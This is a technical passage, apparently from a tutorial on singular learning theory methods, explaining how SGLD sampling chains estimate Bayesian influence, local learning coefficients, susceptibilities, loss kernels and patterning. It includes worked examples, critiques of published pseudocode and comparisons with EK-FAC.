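SGLD uses the same step size ε for every weight, but the loss may curve steeply along one weight and hardly at all along another. A step small enough for the steep direction moves the chain very slowly along the flat one, and localised posteriors of degenerate networks have many flat directions.

Preconditioning gives each weight its own step. Li and colleagues adapted the rule from RMSProp, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. Let ḡ_t be the mean gradient over the minibatch, and let g_t be the whole bracket in the localised update, including the pull. For each weight separately,

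V_t = αV_{t−1} + (1 − α)ḡ_t²

G_t = 1 / (λ + √V_t)

w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2) G_t g_t + N(0, εG_t)

V_t is a running average of squared gradients, and α controls how slowly old gradients fade from it. The preconditioner G_t is large for weights with small gradients. A weight with typical gradients of 0.1 gets a step size of about 10ε, while one with gradients of 10 gets about ε/10. The constant λ prevents division by zero and caps the preconditioner. With the default λ = 10⁻⁵, a weight whose gradient is always zero gets a step size of 100,000ε.

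The noise variance contains the same factor G_t as the drift, for the same reason that step and noise scale together in plain SGLD. The pull toward w* must also be multiplied by G_t. If an implementation rescaled only the loss gradient, each weight would have its own localisation strength, γ/G_t, and the chain would sample a different posterior.

Rescaling also changes the best value for the step size ε. On a network for classifying handwritten digits, Li and colleagues found it to be 0.0005 with preconditioning and 0.5 without. Kreer and colleagues report that preconditioned variants, such as the RMSProp one, gave better results over a wider range of settings. Hitchcock and Hoogland also favour the RMSProp variant after comparing five samplers.

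### The missing correction term

The update above omits a term that the theory requires. When the preconditioner depends on the current weights, the diffusion that keeps p stationary is

dw = ½ [ G(w) ∇ log p(w) + Γ(w) ] dt + G(w)^{1/2} dB

where, for a separate factor per weight, Γ_i = ∂G_i/∂w_i. This correction measures how fast a weight's preconditioner changes as that weight moves. *Sampling via Stochastic Interpolants by Langevin-based Velocity and Initialization Estimation* (2026) includes it, and states that the stationary distribution is then the same as without preconditioning.

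Rajpal and colleagues note that, without Γ, a one-dimensional chain samples from a distribution proportional to p/G. The chain takes small steps where G is small, so it stays there too long. If two regions have equal posterior probability but G is twice as large in one of them, the chain spends a third of its time there instead of half.

Li and colleagues include Γ in their published algorithm but drop it in their experiments to save computation. They argue that it is small because only the newest gradient in the running average depends on the current weights, and that gradient is weighted by 1 − α. They bound the resulting addition to the mean squared error by a constant times (1 − α)²/α³, a factor of about 0.0001 at their default α of 0.99. Rajpal and colleagues, however, call the samples biased unless G is nearly constant where the posterior has most of its mass.

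The effect of the omission depends largely on how far the chain moves over the steps that the running average covers, roughly the last 100 at α = 0.99. If the chain crosses its whole region in that time, G hardly varies and the omission does little harm. If it moves only a short way, G follows the local size of the gradient and behaves like a function of the current weights. The distortion that Rajpal and colleagues describe can then appear, even though Γ looks negligible when calculated from the newest gradient alone. Smaller steps reduce the other errors but make this one more likely. Localisation helps by keeping the chain in a region where gradients may vary less, although they can still grow quickly as the weights leave a minimum.

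Implementations often omit the correction. The pseudocode for all five samplers that Hitchcock and Hoogland tested leaves it out, as do the Adam and RMSProp versions in *Langevin algorithms for Markovian Neural Networks and Deep Stochastic control* (2022). Kreer and colleagues took their preconditioned sampler from an existing software library, and the algorithm printed in their paper is plain SGLD.

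Rajpal and colleagues avoid the correction by adapting a single step size that all the weights share. Their sampler takes shorter steps where the gradient is large and compensates by counting each draw in proportion to the length of its step. It cannot take longer steps in flat directions than in steep ones. In a test on handwritten digits, the sampler did no better than SGLD under a Gaussian prior, but did slightly better under a prior that favours sparse weights and creates sharper curvature.

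### Adam-like and momentum variants

Adam is an optimiser that combines RMSProp's rescaling with momentum, a running average of recent gradients. Kim and colleagues add an Adam-like term to the drift and leave the noise equal for all weights. In the convention used here, their update is

w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2) [ g_t + a · m_t / √(V_t + λ) ] + N(0, ε)

where m_t is the running average of gradients and a sets the strength of the extra term. It is meant to help the chain escape saddle points, where the gradient vanishes although the loss still falls in some directions.

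Kim and colleagues prove that averages along the chain converge to posterior averages, under technical conditions and for a sufficiently small ε. Their simpler momentum version, which adds a · m_t without the division, can sample from the wrong distribution. When ε is small, the weights barely move while the running average updates, so m_t is close to the current gradient. The drift is then about 1 + a times its correct size while the noise is unchanged, so the chain samples from p raised to the power 1 + a. For a Gaussian posterior, the typical setting a = 1 would halve the variance. Their Gaussian test of this version used a = 0.01, which is too small for the effect to be visible. This unintended change in temperature would alter the covariances used for attribution.

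Hitchcock and Hoogland cite Kim and colleagues for the sampler they call AdamSGLD, but their pseudocode describes a different algorithm. It replaces the loss gradient with the gradient's running average, whereas Kim and colleagues add the average to the gradient. It also rescales both the drift and the noise for each weight, as the RMSProp version does.

Two other samplers give the weights a velocity. In stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), the gradient changes the velocity instead of the position, so the chain keeps moving in a consistent direction for several steps. SGHMC also adds friction and matching noise. The stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT) also adjusts the friction, raising it when the weights move too fast for the intended temperature and lowering it when they move too slowly.

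Matching the noise to the friction is easy to get wrong. The SGHMC pseudocode in Hitchcock and Hoogland multiplies the gradient by ε/2 but uses noise with a variance of 2αε, where α is the friction. With this gradient, the variance should be αε, so code that followed the pseudocode would sample at twice the intended temperature.

### Sampling only some of the weights

In weight-restricted sampling, the chain updates only a chosen subset of the weights, such as the attention layers of a language model, and all other weights keep their trained values. The loss is still computed with the whole network. The code sets both the gradient step and the noise to zero for the frozen weights, because weights that received noise without a gradient or a pull to hold them in place would drift at random.

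Kreer and colleagues sampled only attention weights in their language-model experiments, but also let the multilayer perceptron weights vary for their comparison of computing requirements and one further set of results. They note that EK-FAC has a similar restriction. Hitchcock and Hoogland restricted sampling further, to individual attention heads in a small four-layer transformer. Each head has four matrices of 256 by 32 weights, or about 33,000 in total.

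The restricted chain samples the free weights from the localised posterior, conditional on the frozen weights equalling their trained values. This distribution is narrower than the distribution of the same weights when all the weights can move. Suppose two weights have a Gaussian posterior whose curvature matrix has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere. When both are free, each has a variance of 2/3. Freezing one reduces the variance of the other to 1/2, because the frozen weight can no longer move to offset changes in the free one.

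The influence estimate depends on the distribution being sampled. In the Gaussian approximation, its leading term contains only the gradients and curvature with respect to the sampled weights. Two examples that affect each other mainly through the multilayer perceptron layers can therefore appear almost unrelated if the chain samples only attention weights, although ordinary retraining would change both kinds of layer.

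## From loss traces to an influence matrix

The Bayesian influence is minus the covariance of two losses, so we only need to record the loss on each example at every draw of the SGLD chain. We don't have to keep any of the hundreds or thousands of sets of weights the chain passes through.

### The estimation algorithm

The procedure that Kreer and colleagues published needs an attribution set, which contains the training examples to score, and a query set, which contains the examples whose losses one wants to explain. The minibatches that move the chain come from the training data as a whole. The steps are:

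1. Set the weights to their trained values w*.
2. Run the network forward on every example in the attribution and query sets, and store each loss.
3. Draw a random minibatch from the training data, compute its gradient and take one SGLD step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chain has T draws.
5. Run the other chains in the same way, starting each one at w*, for a total of C chains.
6. Compute the covariance between every attribution trace and every query trace over all CT draws.

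For attribution example i and query j, step 6 computes

Ĉ_ij = 1/(CT − 1) · Σ_k (ℓ_i(w_k) − ℓ̄_i)(φ_j(w_k) − φ̄_j)

where k runs over all the draws and the bars denote averages over them. The estimated influence is −Ĉ_ij, with a further factor of β if its size matters. The result is a matrix with one row per attribution example and one column per query. If the same examples serve as both, the matrix is symmetric, with the variance of each example's loss on its diagonal. *The Loss Kernel* is named after this symmetric matrix.

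The forward passes in step 2 don't affect the chain's path, so we can score an example that the sampler never trains on. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this with a small language model, using minibatches from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and recording losses on synthetic sequences of random tokens. An example outside the training data has a data weight of 0, so its covariance estimates the effect of adding it.

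The published pseudocode stores draw t of chain c in column (c − 1)C + t, but the correct column is (c − 1)T + t. With C = 4 chains of T = 500 draws, code that copied this error would overwrite most of the earlier chains with later ones and leave 1,488 of the 2,000 columns at zero. Lee and colleagues reprint the same index. The error is probably only in the pseudocode, since Kreer and colleagues describe the stored losses in one experiment as an array with a separate axis for chains.

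### Six draws by hand

Suppose one chain produces six draws, and the attribution set contains two examples, A and B.

| Draw | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (w*) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

At the first draw, A's loss is 0.6 below its mean and the query loss is 0.3 below its own, so the product of the two deviations is 0.18. The products for the six draws are 0.18, −0.04, −0.04, 0.04, 0 and 0.24. Their sum is 0.38, and dividing by 5 gives a covariance of 0.076. The same calculation for B gives 0.10 / 5 = 0.020.

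The correlation divides the covariance by the standard deviations of both losses, which are 0.522 for A, 0.089 for B and 0.237 for the query:

ρ_A = 0.076 / (0.522 × 0.237) = 0.62

ρ_B = 0.020 / (0.089 × 0.237) = 0.94

Both covariances are positive, so both examples help the query. A has nearly four times the influence of B when measured by covariance, but B ranks first when measured by correlation.

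The algorithm records losses before it takes a step, so the first draw is always w*. All three losses are at or near their lowest there, which makes them appear to rise and fall together. Without that draw, the covariance for A falls from 0.076 to 0.041, and for B from 0.020 to 0.016. The first draw matters much less when there are a hundred draws instead of six, but the next few draws are also close to w*. A burn-in period discards these early draws.

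### Pooling the chains

Step 6 treats the draws from all the chains as one long sequence. The consequence follows from the law of total covariance, which Lee and colleagues use to analyse a posterior split between two stages of learning. Applied to chains of equal length, and ignoring a small correction for the finite number of draws, it gives

pooled covariance = average covariance within the chains + covariance of the chain averages

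Suppose the losses on two examples are uncorrelated within each of two chains, but average 1.0 and 2.0 in one chain and 1.4 and 2.6 in the other. The term for the chain averages is then ¼ × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the pooled covariance is 0.06 even though the covariance within each chain is zero.

This extra term can reflect real variation that no single chain has captured. If the chains move slowly through one connected region, each covers a different part of it in the time available, so their averages differ. Averaging the separate covariances would then underestimate the influence. But if the chains have settled in different basins, pooling weights each basin by the number of chains that reached it, which need not match its posterior probability. Kreer and colleagues justify pooling by arguing that duplicate samples are unlikely, but this doesn't address the weighting problem. Comparing the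 chain averages before pooling takes little computation and shows how large the extra term is.

### Covariance and correlation

Correlation divides covariance by the standard deviations of the query's loss and the training example's loss. For a fixed query, the first is the same for every training example, so only the second can make the rankings by covariance and correlation differ. In the six draws, A's loss varies 5.8 times as much as B's, but B's correlation is only 1.5 times A's, so A has the larger covariance.

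The derivation uses covariance, which compares the effects of changing each example's weight by the same amount. An example whose loss varies a lot between nearby networks shifts the posterior more when its weight changes. Correlation instead compares the effects of changing each example's weight by an amount inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its loss. This is a less natural intervention, but correlation may better measure whether two examples depend on the same features of the network.

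Covariances with the query can also be added across a group of examples, and β times their sum is the first-order effect of removing the group. A sum of correlations has no such meaning, because each correlation has been divided by a different number.

The argument for correlation is mainly practical. Kreer and colleagues point out that a few high-variance examples can dominate the raw covariances, and they use correlations for all their visual comparisons of influential examples. Lee and colleagues tracked influence through training and found correlations more stable, and therefore easier to follow from one saved copy of the network to the next. Correlations are less reliable when a loss barely varies, because the covariance and the standard deviation are then both small and noisy. If the loss does not vary at all, the correlation is undefined, and *The Loss Kernel* sets it to zero.

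The choice usually changes the sign as well. A helpful example has a negative Bayesian influence, but its loss correlates positively with the query loss. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports the correlation directly so that its Bayesian and classical scores have the same interpretation. It compares original training responses with aligned versions of them and scores both versions using the same sampled weights, so any difference between the two scores comes from the responses and not from different draws.

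### Influence between individual tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each one from those before it. The loss on a sequence is the sum of its token losses:

ℓ_i(w) = Σ_s ℓ_{i,s}(w)

A forward pass computes all the token losses anyway. Storing them separately instead of adding them up therefore gives every token its own trace, with no extra passes through the network. The influence of token s in sequence i on token s′ in sequence j is

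−Cov(ℓ_{i,s}, ℓ_{j,s′})

and a single matrix multiplication gives these covariances for all pairs at once. Lee and colleagues recorded 600 sequences of 55 tokens from a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models of different sizes, all trained on the Pile. Four chains of 200 draws produced about 26 million token losses, enough to fill a matrix with more than a billion entries.

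A token's influence measures the effect of giving more weight to predicting that token. The token stays in the text as context for later tokens, so its influence does not estimate the effect of deleting it.

In Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found the strongest correlations between tokens with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", or "objectives" and "goals". These are selected examples, not a measured success rate. Repetition can also produce high scores. When the query was a long answer about an assistant's objective function, the highest-ranked samples shared many tokens with it, and in one, the word "to" supplied most of the influence. Lee and colleagues left out pairs of identical tokens when they averaged influence over groups, because such pairs might have spuriously high covariances.

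Covariance is linear in each argument, so the influence of one sequence on another is exactly the sum of the influences between their tokens. Correlations are not additive in this way. In a fine-tuning experiment, Kreer and colleagues computed sequence scores by averaging token covariances and, separately, by averaging the losses before taking correlations. The two sets of scores agreed equally well with retraining, but the second method was orders of magnitude faster.

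EK-FAC, the Kronecker-factored approximation to the classical influence function, usually scores only the effect of each training token on the entire query, which corresponds to summing the Bayesian matrix over the query tokens. It could in principle separate the query tokens too, but a simple implementation would have to propagate a separate gradient for each training token, and its memory use would grow with sequence length.

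DevInterp's *A library for doing research on developmental interpretability* (2026) describes software from Timaeus that implements the Bayesian estimate. The software can return correlations or covariances, by token or by sequence. It writes the token losses to disk, so researchers can run the chain once and use the traces for several analyses. The current version is built for language models and sequences of equal length.

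### Time and memory

Kreer and colleagues compare how the two methods' computing requirements grow. In the table, N is the total number of draws, n_a the number of attribution examples, q the number of queries and d the number of weights. EK-FAC first fits its curvature approximation on N_fit examples. The sums are over layers, where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs of each layer.

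| | Bayesian influence | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting time | none | N_fit · d + Σ (d_in³ + d_out³) |
| Scoring time | N · (n_a + q) · d | n_a · q · d |
| Extra memory | N · (n_a + q) | Σ (d_in² + d_out²) |

The cubic term comes from decomposing the two small matrices for each layer. Doubling the width of every layer multiplies the work of decomposition by eight, while the number of weights and the time for a forward pass grow about fourfold. The Bayesian method avoids the decomposition but has to run every attribution and query example through the network at each draw.

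Storing the loss traces usually takes little memory. With 2,000 draws, 400 attribution sequences and 18 queries, the sequence-level traces contain 836,000 numbers. Separate traces for 150 tokens per sequence would bring this to about 125 million, or half a gigabyte at four bytes each. A running estimate of the covariances would store only (n_a + q)² numbers instead of the traces, which saves memory when there are more draws than examples.

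Kreer and colleagues used these numbers of sequences and draws to time both methods on Pythia models of increasing size, with four Nvidia A100 GPUs. They cut or padded each sequence to 150 tokens and kept the sampler settings the same for every model. For the largest models, the Bayesian method was about two orders of magnitude faster and had the same peak GPU memory use. EK-FAC also had to save its fitted factors to disk, where they took up 41 GiB for Pythia-2.8B.

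The size of that gap depends on how the test was set up. Fitting EK-FAC used a million text samples, and with only 18 queries, each query's share of that work was large. To avoid running out of memory, Kreer and colleagues also used a setting that moves part of the EK-FAC computation to the slower main processor. The Bayesian method ran 836,000 sequences forward and used another 64,000 in SGLD steps, which is close to EK-FAC's million, so sequence counts alone would not produce a hundredfold difference. The decompositions and the memory-saving mode probably explain much of the rest. The test measured only computing requirements, because retraining models of this size to check the scores would have taken too much compute.

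EK-FAC takes less compute than the Bayesian method when the network is small or when many queries can share one fit. Kreer and colleagues found it about five times faster on a ResNet-9, an image classifier with two million parameters, with 10,000 test images as queries. They attribute this largely to EK-FAC's short fitting stage. The Bayesian method used 400 draws in this test, so scoring a tenth of the 47,500 training images took 5.9 million forward passes.

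The formulas for scoring time leave out constant factors, so the Bayesian method isn't necessarily faster with this many queries, even though its work grows with n_a + q and not with their product. Once EK-FAC has the gradients, comparing a pair of examples takes one multiplication per weight. A forward pass through a convolutional network takes many more, because it applies the same weights at many positions in the image.

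EK-FAC is also preferable for repeated use because its saved factors work for any later query on the same network. The Bayesian method would need the new query's loss at every earlier draw, which requires rerunning the chains unless the weights from each draw were saved. Saving 2,000 full copies of Pythia-2.8B at two bytes per weight would take about 11 terabytes.

Neither timing test includes the search for good sampler settings, which Kreer and colleagues say could take longer than the estimate itself. They found that EK-FAC worked well with its default settings. The limitations listed in their conference slides include a scale of about 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters.

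### Published settings

Kreer and colleagues used the following settings in their main experiments. Here m is the minibatch size, C the number of chains, T the number of draws per chain and b the number of burn-in steps. The other columns are the step size ε, the inverse temperature nβ and the localisation strength γ.

| Experiment | Model and data | m | C | T | b | ε | nβ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
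| Vision | Inception-v1, ImageNet | 256 | 15 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 1,000 |
| Language | Pythia-2.8B, the Pile | 64 | 5 | 1,000 | 100 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Scaling | Pythia models, the Pile | 32 | 4 | 500 | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 300 |
| Image retraining | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 | 10,000 |
| Language retraining | Pythia-14M, Wikipedia text | 128 | 4 | 300 | 150 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 800 | 50,000 |

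The examples of influential images and tokens come from the vision and language experiments. In the retraining experiments, Kreer and colleagues compared the scores with the losses of networks trained on random subsets of the data.

The inverse temperature varies by a factor of 200 across the table, the localisation strength by a factor of 167 and the step size by a factor of 125. Even the language and scaling experiments, which both sampled Pythia models on text from the Pile, differ by a factor of 67 in nβ. For Pythia-14M, Lee and colleagues used a step size of 10⁻⁶ and no burn-in, and tried nβ values of 256 and 1,024 and γ values of 500 and 1,000. They report that the overall pattern of influence through training changed little between these values, but they tested a far narrower range than the table covers.

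## Other quantities estimated from the same chains

Researchers also use SGLD chains to estimate other properties of a trained network. The formulas use averages or covariances over the draws and differ mainly in their inputs. In the table, φ is an observable, ℓ_i and ℓ_j are the losses on single examples, and L is the mean training loss.

| Quantity | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Local learning coefficient | nβ(E[L] − L(w*)) | how quickly the volume of low-loss weights shrinks |
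| Bayesian influence | −Cov(φ, ℓ_i) | the effect of giving one example more weight |
| Susceptibility | −Cov(φ, ℓ_i − L) | the effect of shifting the data mixture toward one example |
| Loss kernel | Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j) | how similarly the network treats two inputs |

### The local learning coefficient

Let V(t) be the volume of weights near w* whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than t. For small t,

V(t) ≈ c · t^λ

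where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Some minima add a logarithmic factor. At a bowl-shaped minimum with d weights, λ is d/2, and degenerate minima have lower values. Lau and colleagues also describe λ as the number of extra bits of precision the weights need in order to halve an excess loss that is already small.

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ from the average loss along a chain:

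λ̂ = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w*))

The exponent λ can be recovered from the average excess loss under the posterior. The volume of weights with an excess loss close to t is proportional to the derivative of V, and so to t^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this by exp(−nβt). Once normalised, the product is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ. This argument ignores localisation and assumes that nβ is large enough to keep the chain where the power law holds.

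In the three-point example, the mean loss exceeds its minimum by u²/2, which averages 1/6 under the posterior N(2, 1/3). Multiplying by n = 3 gives 1/2, the correct value for one weight. Setting γ = 3 narrows the posterior and lowers the estimate to 1/4, so the pull makes the minimum look more degenerate than it is.

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n. At that temperature the average summed loss is approximately nL(w*) + λ log n, which matches the leading terms of the free energy, a standard Bayesian measure of how well a model explains its data. For 50,000 examples, about the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, this gives nβ ≈ 4,600. Kreer and colleagues used nβ = 200 to estimate influence on CIFAR-10.

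The estimator can be checked on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together without any nonlinear step, because theory gives their exact coefficients. The estimates were close to the exact values, even when w* came from ordinary training. For an 18-layer image classifier the true values are unknown, so only comparisons between training runs are informative. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower coefficients and higher test accuracy, although the training loss had fallen to zero in most runs.

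### Why a correct mean does not guarantee correct covariances

Where the LLC is known, it is a convenient test of samplers and their settings. But a chain can estimate it correctly and still get the influences wrong. Suppose a network has two weights that each contribute 1/2 to the coefficient. A faulty chain might give the first weight a variance 50% too large and the second a variance 50% too small. The errors cancel in the average loss, so the estimate is still 1. But the covariance between two examples' losses is 50% too large if both losses depend linearly on the first weight, and 50% too small if both depend linearly on the second. The first influence is therefore overstated threefold relative to the second, which can change their order.

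At best, the coefficient determines the sum of the entries in the influence matrix. The covariances over all pairs of training examples add up to the variance of the summed loss, which is λ/β² for the gamma distribution above. In the three-point example, the covariances add up to 1/2, but individual entries range from −1.28 to 1.39.

Estimating the LLC also takes less computation than estimating influence, because it doesn't need separate forward passes. Lau and colleagues estimate L(w) at each draw using the minibatch loss that the SGLD step already computes. The sampling errors in these estimates tend to average out over many draws.

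### Susceptibilities

In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to an outside influence, for example how much its magnetisation changes in an applied magnetic field. *Structural Inference* applies the idea to neural networks, measuring how strongly a network's posterior responds to a small shift in the data distribution.

Suppose a fraction h of the training mixture moves to example i, and everything else shrinks to make room. The mean loss becomes

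L_h(w) = (1 − h) L(w) + h ℓ_i(w) = L(w) + h (ℓ_i(w) − L(w))

The posterior's exponent contains −nβL_h, so differentiating with respect to h brings down a factor of −nβ(ℓ_i − L). The rest of the derivation is the same as for influence. Dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility:

χ_i = (1/nβ) · dE[φ]/dh = −Cov(φ, ℓ_i − L)

Ordinary influence measures the effect of raising v_i while leaving the other data weights at 1, so the total weight grows. Wang and colleagues show that the mixture shift sets v_i to 1 − h + nh and every other data weight to 1 − h, which keeps the total at n. The subtracted L accounts for the weight taken from the whole dataset.

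In the three-point example L is u²/2 plus a constant, so ℓ_z − L is −a·u plus a constant, where a is the point's position relative to the mean. For the same query as before, the point 3, the two quantities are:

| Training point | −Cov(φ, ℓ_i) | −Cov(φ, ℓ_i − L) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.722 | −0.667 |
| 2 | −0.056 | 0 |
| 0 | +0.611 | +0.667 |
| Sum | −0.167 | 0 |

The small influence of the point 2 comes only from narrowing the posterior. Shifting the mixture toward that point takes the same amount of weight from the data as a whole, so the posterior keeps its width and the effect disappears. The susceptibilities here equal the classical influences only because all three losses have the same curvature.

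For a fixed observable, subtracting L changes every score by the same amount, so the ranking of examples stays the same but the zero point moves. An example that mildly helps a query has a negative influence, but its susceptibility is positive if the average example helps more. The centred version suits questions about a fixed training budget, where more of one kind of data means less of the others. It also removes the effect of scaling up every data weight by the same factor, which narrows the posterior without moving the minimum of the loss and has no clear counterpart in training.

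The data can also shift along a parameter with a physical meaning, and the derivative of the mean loss with respect to that parameter then replaces ℓ_i − L. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer on 16 × 16 grids of occupied and empty sites in which a connected path of occupied sites always ran from bottom to top. The parameter was the density of occupied sites. Over all sites, the susceptibility mostly reflected how well the model fitted each density. When they counted only the losses at sites that had to be occupied for a path to exist, the susceptibility was positive at every density, which they took to mean that sparser grids would make the path rule easier to learn. They retrained the model on sparser and denser mixtures, and it learned the rule faster from the sparser ones. The susceptibility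 over all sites did not suggest this result, so the prediction depended on choosing the right sites to count.

### Observables for parts of a network

An observable can also describe one component of a network, such as an attention head, which is a group of weights that a transformer uses to move information between tokens. In *Structural Inference*, the observable for a head is the rise in the mean loss, L(w) − L(w*), when only that head's weights vary. The average of this observable is the excess loss from the LLC estimator restricted to that head, so its susceptibility roughly measures how a data shift would change the head's learning coefficient.

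These observables require additional chains, because a chain that moves the whole network never returns the other weights exactly to their trained values. The published estimator runs one restricted chain per head and one full chain:

χ̂ = −E_C[(L − L(w*)) (ℓ − L)] + E_C[L − L(w*)] · E_full[ℓ − L]

Here ℓ is the loss on one token, E_C averages over the head's chain and E_full over the full chain. If both used the same draws, this would be an ordinary negative covariance. With separate chains it equals the negative covariance within the head's chain plus

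E_C[L − L(w*)] · (E_full[ℓ − L] − E_C[ℓ − L])

For a given token, E_full[ℓ − L] is the same whichever head is scored, so this extra term can make the heads' responses look more alike than the covariances alone would.

A negative susceptibility usually means that changes to the head which raise the overall loss also raise the loss on this token. *Structural Inference* interprets a negative value as the head helping to predict the token, and a positive value as the head suppressing it.

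The experiments used a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 heads. Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variation in a table of numbers. Here, the first component was nearly uniform across heads and explained 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other. *Structural Inference* attributes this component to word segmentation because it separates the starts of words from their ends, though the extra term in the estimator may also contribute.

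The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it picked out the induction circuit, a set of heads that continue a repeated sequence the way it continued before. Earlier work had already identified this circuit in the same network. The same component appeared in all four networks trained from different random seeds, so it is unlikely to be sampling noise. The computation grows with the number of heads. Analyzing a single checkpoint with 384 heads cost about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B.

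### Clustering tokens by their susceptibilities

A token's susceptibilities, one for each head, form a vector, and tokens with similar vectors affect the network in similar ways. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed these vectors for 780,000 tokens in context, using Pythia-14M and 13 kinds of text from the Pile. They subtracted each token's average across heads, which removes the part common to all heads, and linked each token to its nearest neighbours. They then searched the resulting graph for groups of tokens with many links inside the group and few to tokens outside it.

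The search found 510 clusters. One contained the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, and another contained endings such as "'m" and "'ve". Some clusters separated different uses of the same token, such as full stops in decimal numbers and full stops at the end of statements.

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters with modes, which are patterns in how contexts predict the next token. The modes come from a singular value decomposition of the table of next-token probabilities, which breaks it into paired patterns of contexts and continuations. A token's susceptibility vector is, up to a constant, a sum of the network's responses to the modes, weighted by how far each mode accounts for that token. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore have similar vectors. This explanation of the observed clusters remains a hypothesis, because computing the modes would require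 the true probability of every continuation.

Sparse autoencoders, which look for recurring patterns in a network's activations, provide some independent support for the clusters. Half of the clusters matched a feature that autoencoders found in the larger Pythia-70M. This comparison does not establish whether the other half are errors or patterns that the autoencoders missed. The clusters also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

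### The loss kernel

Attribution uses the covariance between the loss on a training example and the loss on a query. *The Loss Kernel* computes this covariance for any two inputs and treats it as a measure of similarity. If the same changes to the weights raise both losses, the network probably handles the two inputs in related ways.

The paper converts the correlation R into a distance, 1 − R, for maps and clusters. In the three-point example, the losses on 0 and 4 have a correlation of −0.92 because moving the weight toward one point moves it away from the other, so their distance is 1.92. The loss on 2 has a correlation of 0.2 with each of the other two, which gives a distance of 0.8.

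When a network solves two tasks with separate sets of weights, the covariance between their losses should be zero. *The Loss Kernel* tested this on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with a separate vocabulary for each task. Across 10,000 inputs, the covariances between tasks were close to zero and those within a task were much larger. A map based on the distances showed one cluster for each task and a small third cluster for dividing zero, where the answer is always zero. These results agree with the theory, but the researchers could not confirm that the network used separate weights.

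They also computed the correlations for 10,000 ImageNet validation images with the image classifier Inception-v1. The map separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and grouped dogs, birds and insects within the animals. These groupings broadly matched WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning and supplies ImageNet's class hierarchy. The calculation took three hours on four A100 GPUs. The results depend on the localisation strength γ, and a high correlation does not show that the network uses the same mechanism for both inputs.

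### Patterning

Susceptibilities predict how an observable will respond to a change in the data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) reverse the calculation by choosing the response they want and solving for the data weights that should produce it.

The susceptibilities form a response matrix χ with one row per observable and one column per training example. Let s contain small changes to the data weights that add up to zero. To first order, the expected observables change by

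dμ = β χ s

There are usually far more examples than observables, so many choices of s give the same response. The pseudo-inverse χ⁺ selects the one with the smallest sum of squares:

s = (1/β) χ⁺ dμ

In the three-point example there is one observable, and χ = (−2/3, 0, 2/3) for the points 4, 2 and 0. Its pseudo-inverse has entries −3/4, 0 and 3/4. To lower the expected query loss by 0.1, the method changes the weight of the point 4 to 1.075 and of the point 0 to 0.925. This moves the fitted mean to 2.1 and lowers the loss by 0.095. A target reduction of 0.5 gives weights of 1.375 and 0.625 but lowers the loss by only 0.375, because the response is no longer linear over such a large change.

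With several observables, the singular value decomposition of χ pairs each pattern of data weights with a pattern of responses and gives the strength of the link between them. The pseudo-inverse divides by that strength, so weakly linked responses need large changes to the data. To first order, no reweighting can produce a response that has no link to the data weights.

Dividing by the strength also magnifies sampling errors. If a link has a true strength of 0.02 and the chain estimates 0.01, the method changes the data weights along that pattern by twice as much as it should. Wang and colleagues note that the pseudo-inverse of an accurate estimate of χ can still be inaccurate. Adding a small positive number to the diagonal of χχᵀ before inverting it avoids the problem, as damping does for classical influence functions. Wang and colleagues did not use this correction when they applied patterning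 to a reward model with 9 billion parameters.

Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on small transformers. In a 3-million-parameter language model, they reweighted tokens along the data pattern linked to the induction circuit. The circuit formed earlier when those tokens had more weight, and later or not at all when they had less.

Their other main experiment used strings of brackets that fit two rules equally well, one requiring the brackets to nest correctly and the other requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. When two solutions have the same loss, the posterior gives more weight to the one with the lower learning coefficient, by a factor that grows roughly as n raised to the difference between the coefficients. Wang and Murfet calculated how each training string affected the coefficient of each solution, then changed the data to raise the coefficient of the unwanted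 solution. Retraining on the changed data shifted the proportion of networks that learned each rule.

These experiments assume that ordinary training tends to find the solutions the posterior favours, which Wang and Murfet describe as a hypothesis with some support. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises the related concern that susceptibilities are averages over a posterior around the current weights, with no independent continuation of training to test whether the response is reproducible. Patterning partly addresses this concern because it retrains the network on the new data weights, but it tests the combined effect of many reweighted examples and could succeed even if many of the individual susceptibilities were inaccurate.

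## How temperature and localisation change what is measured

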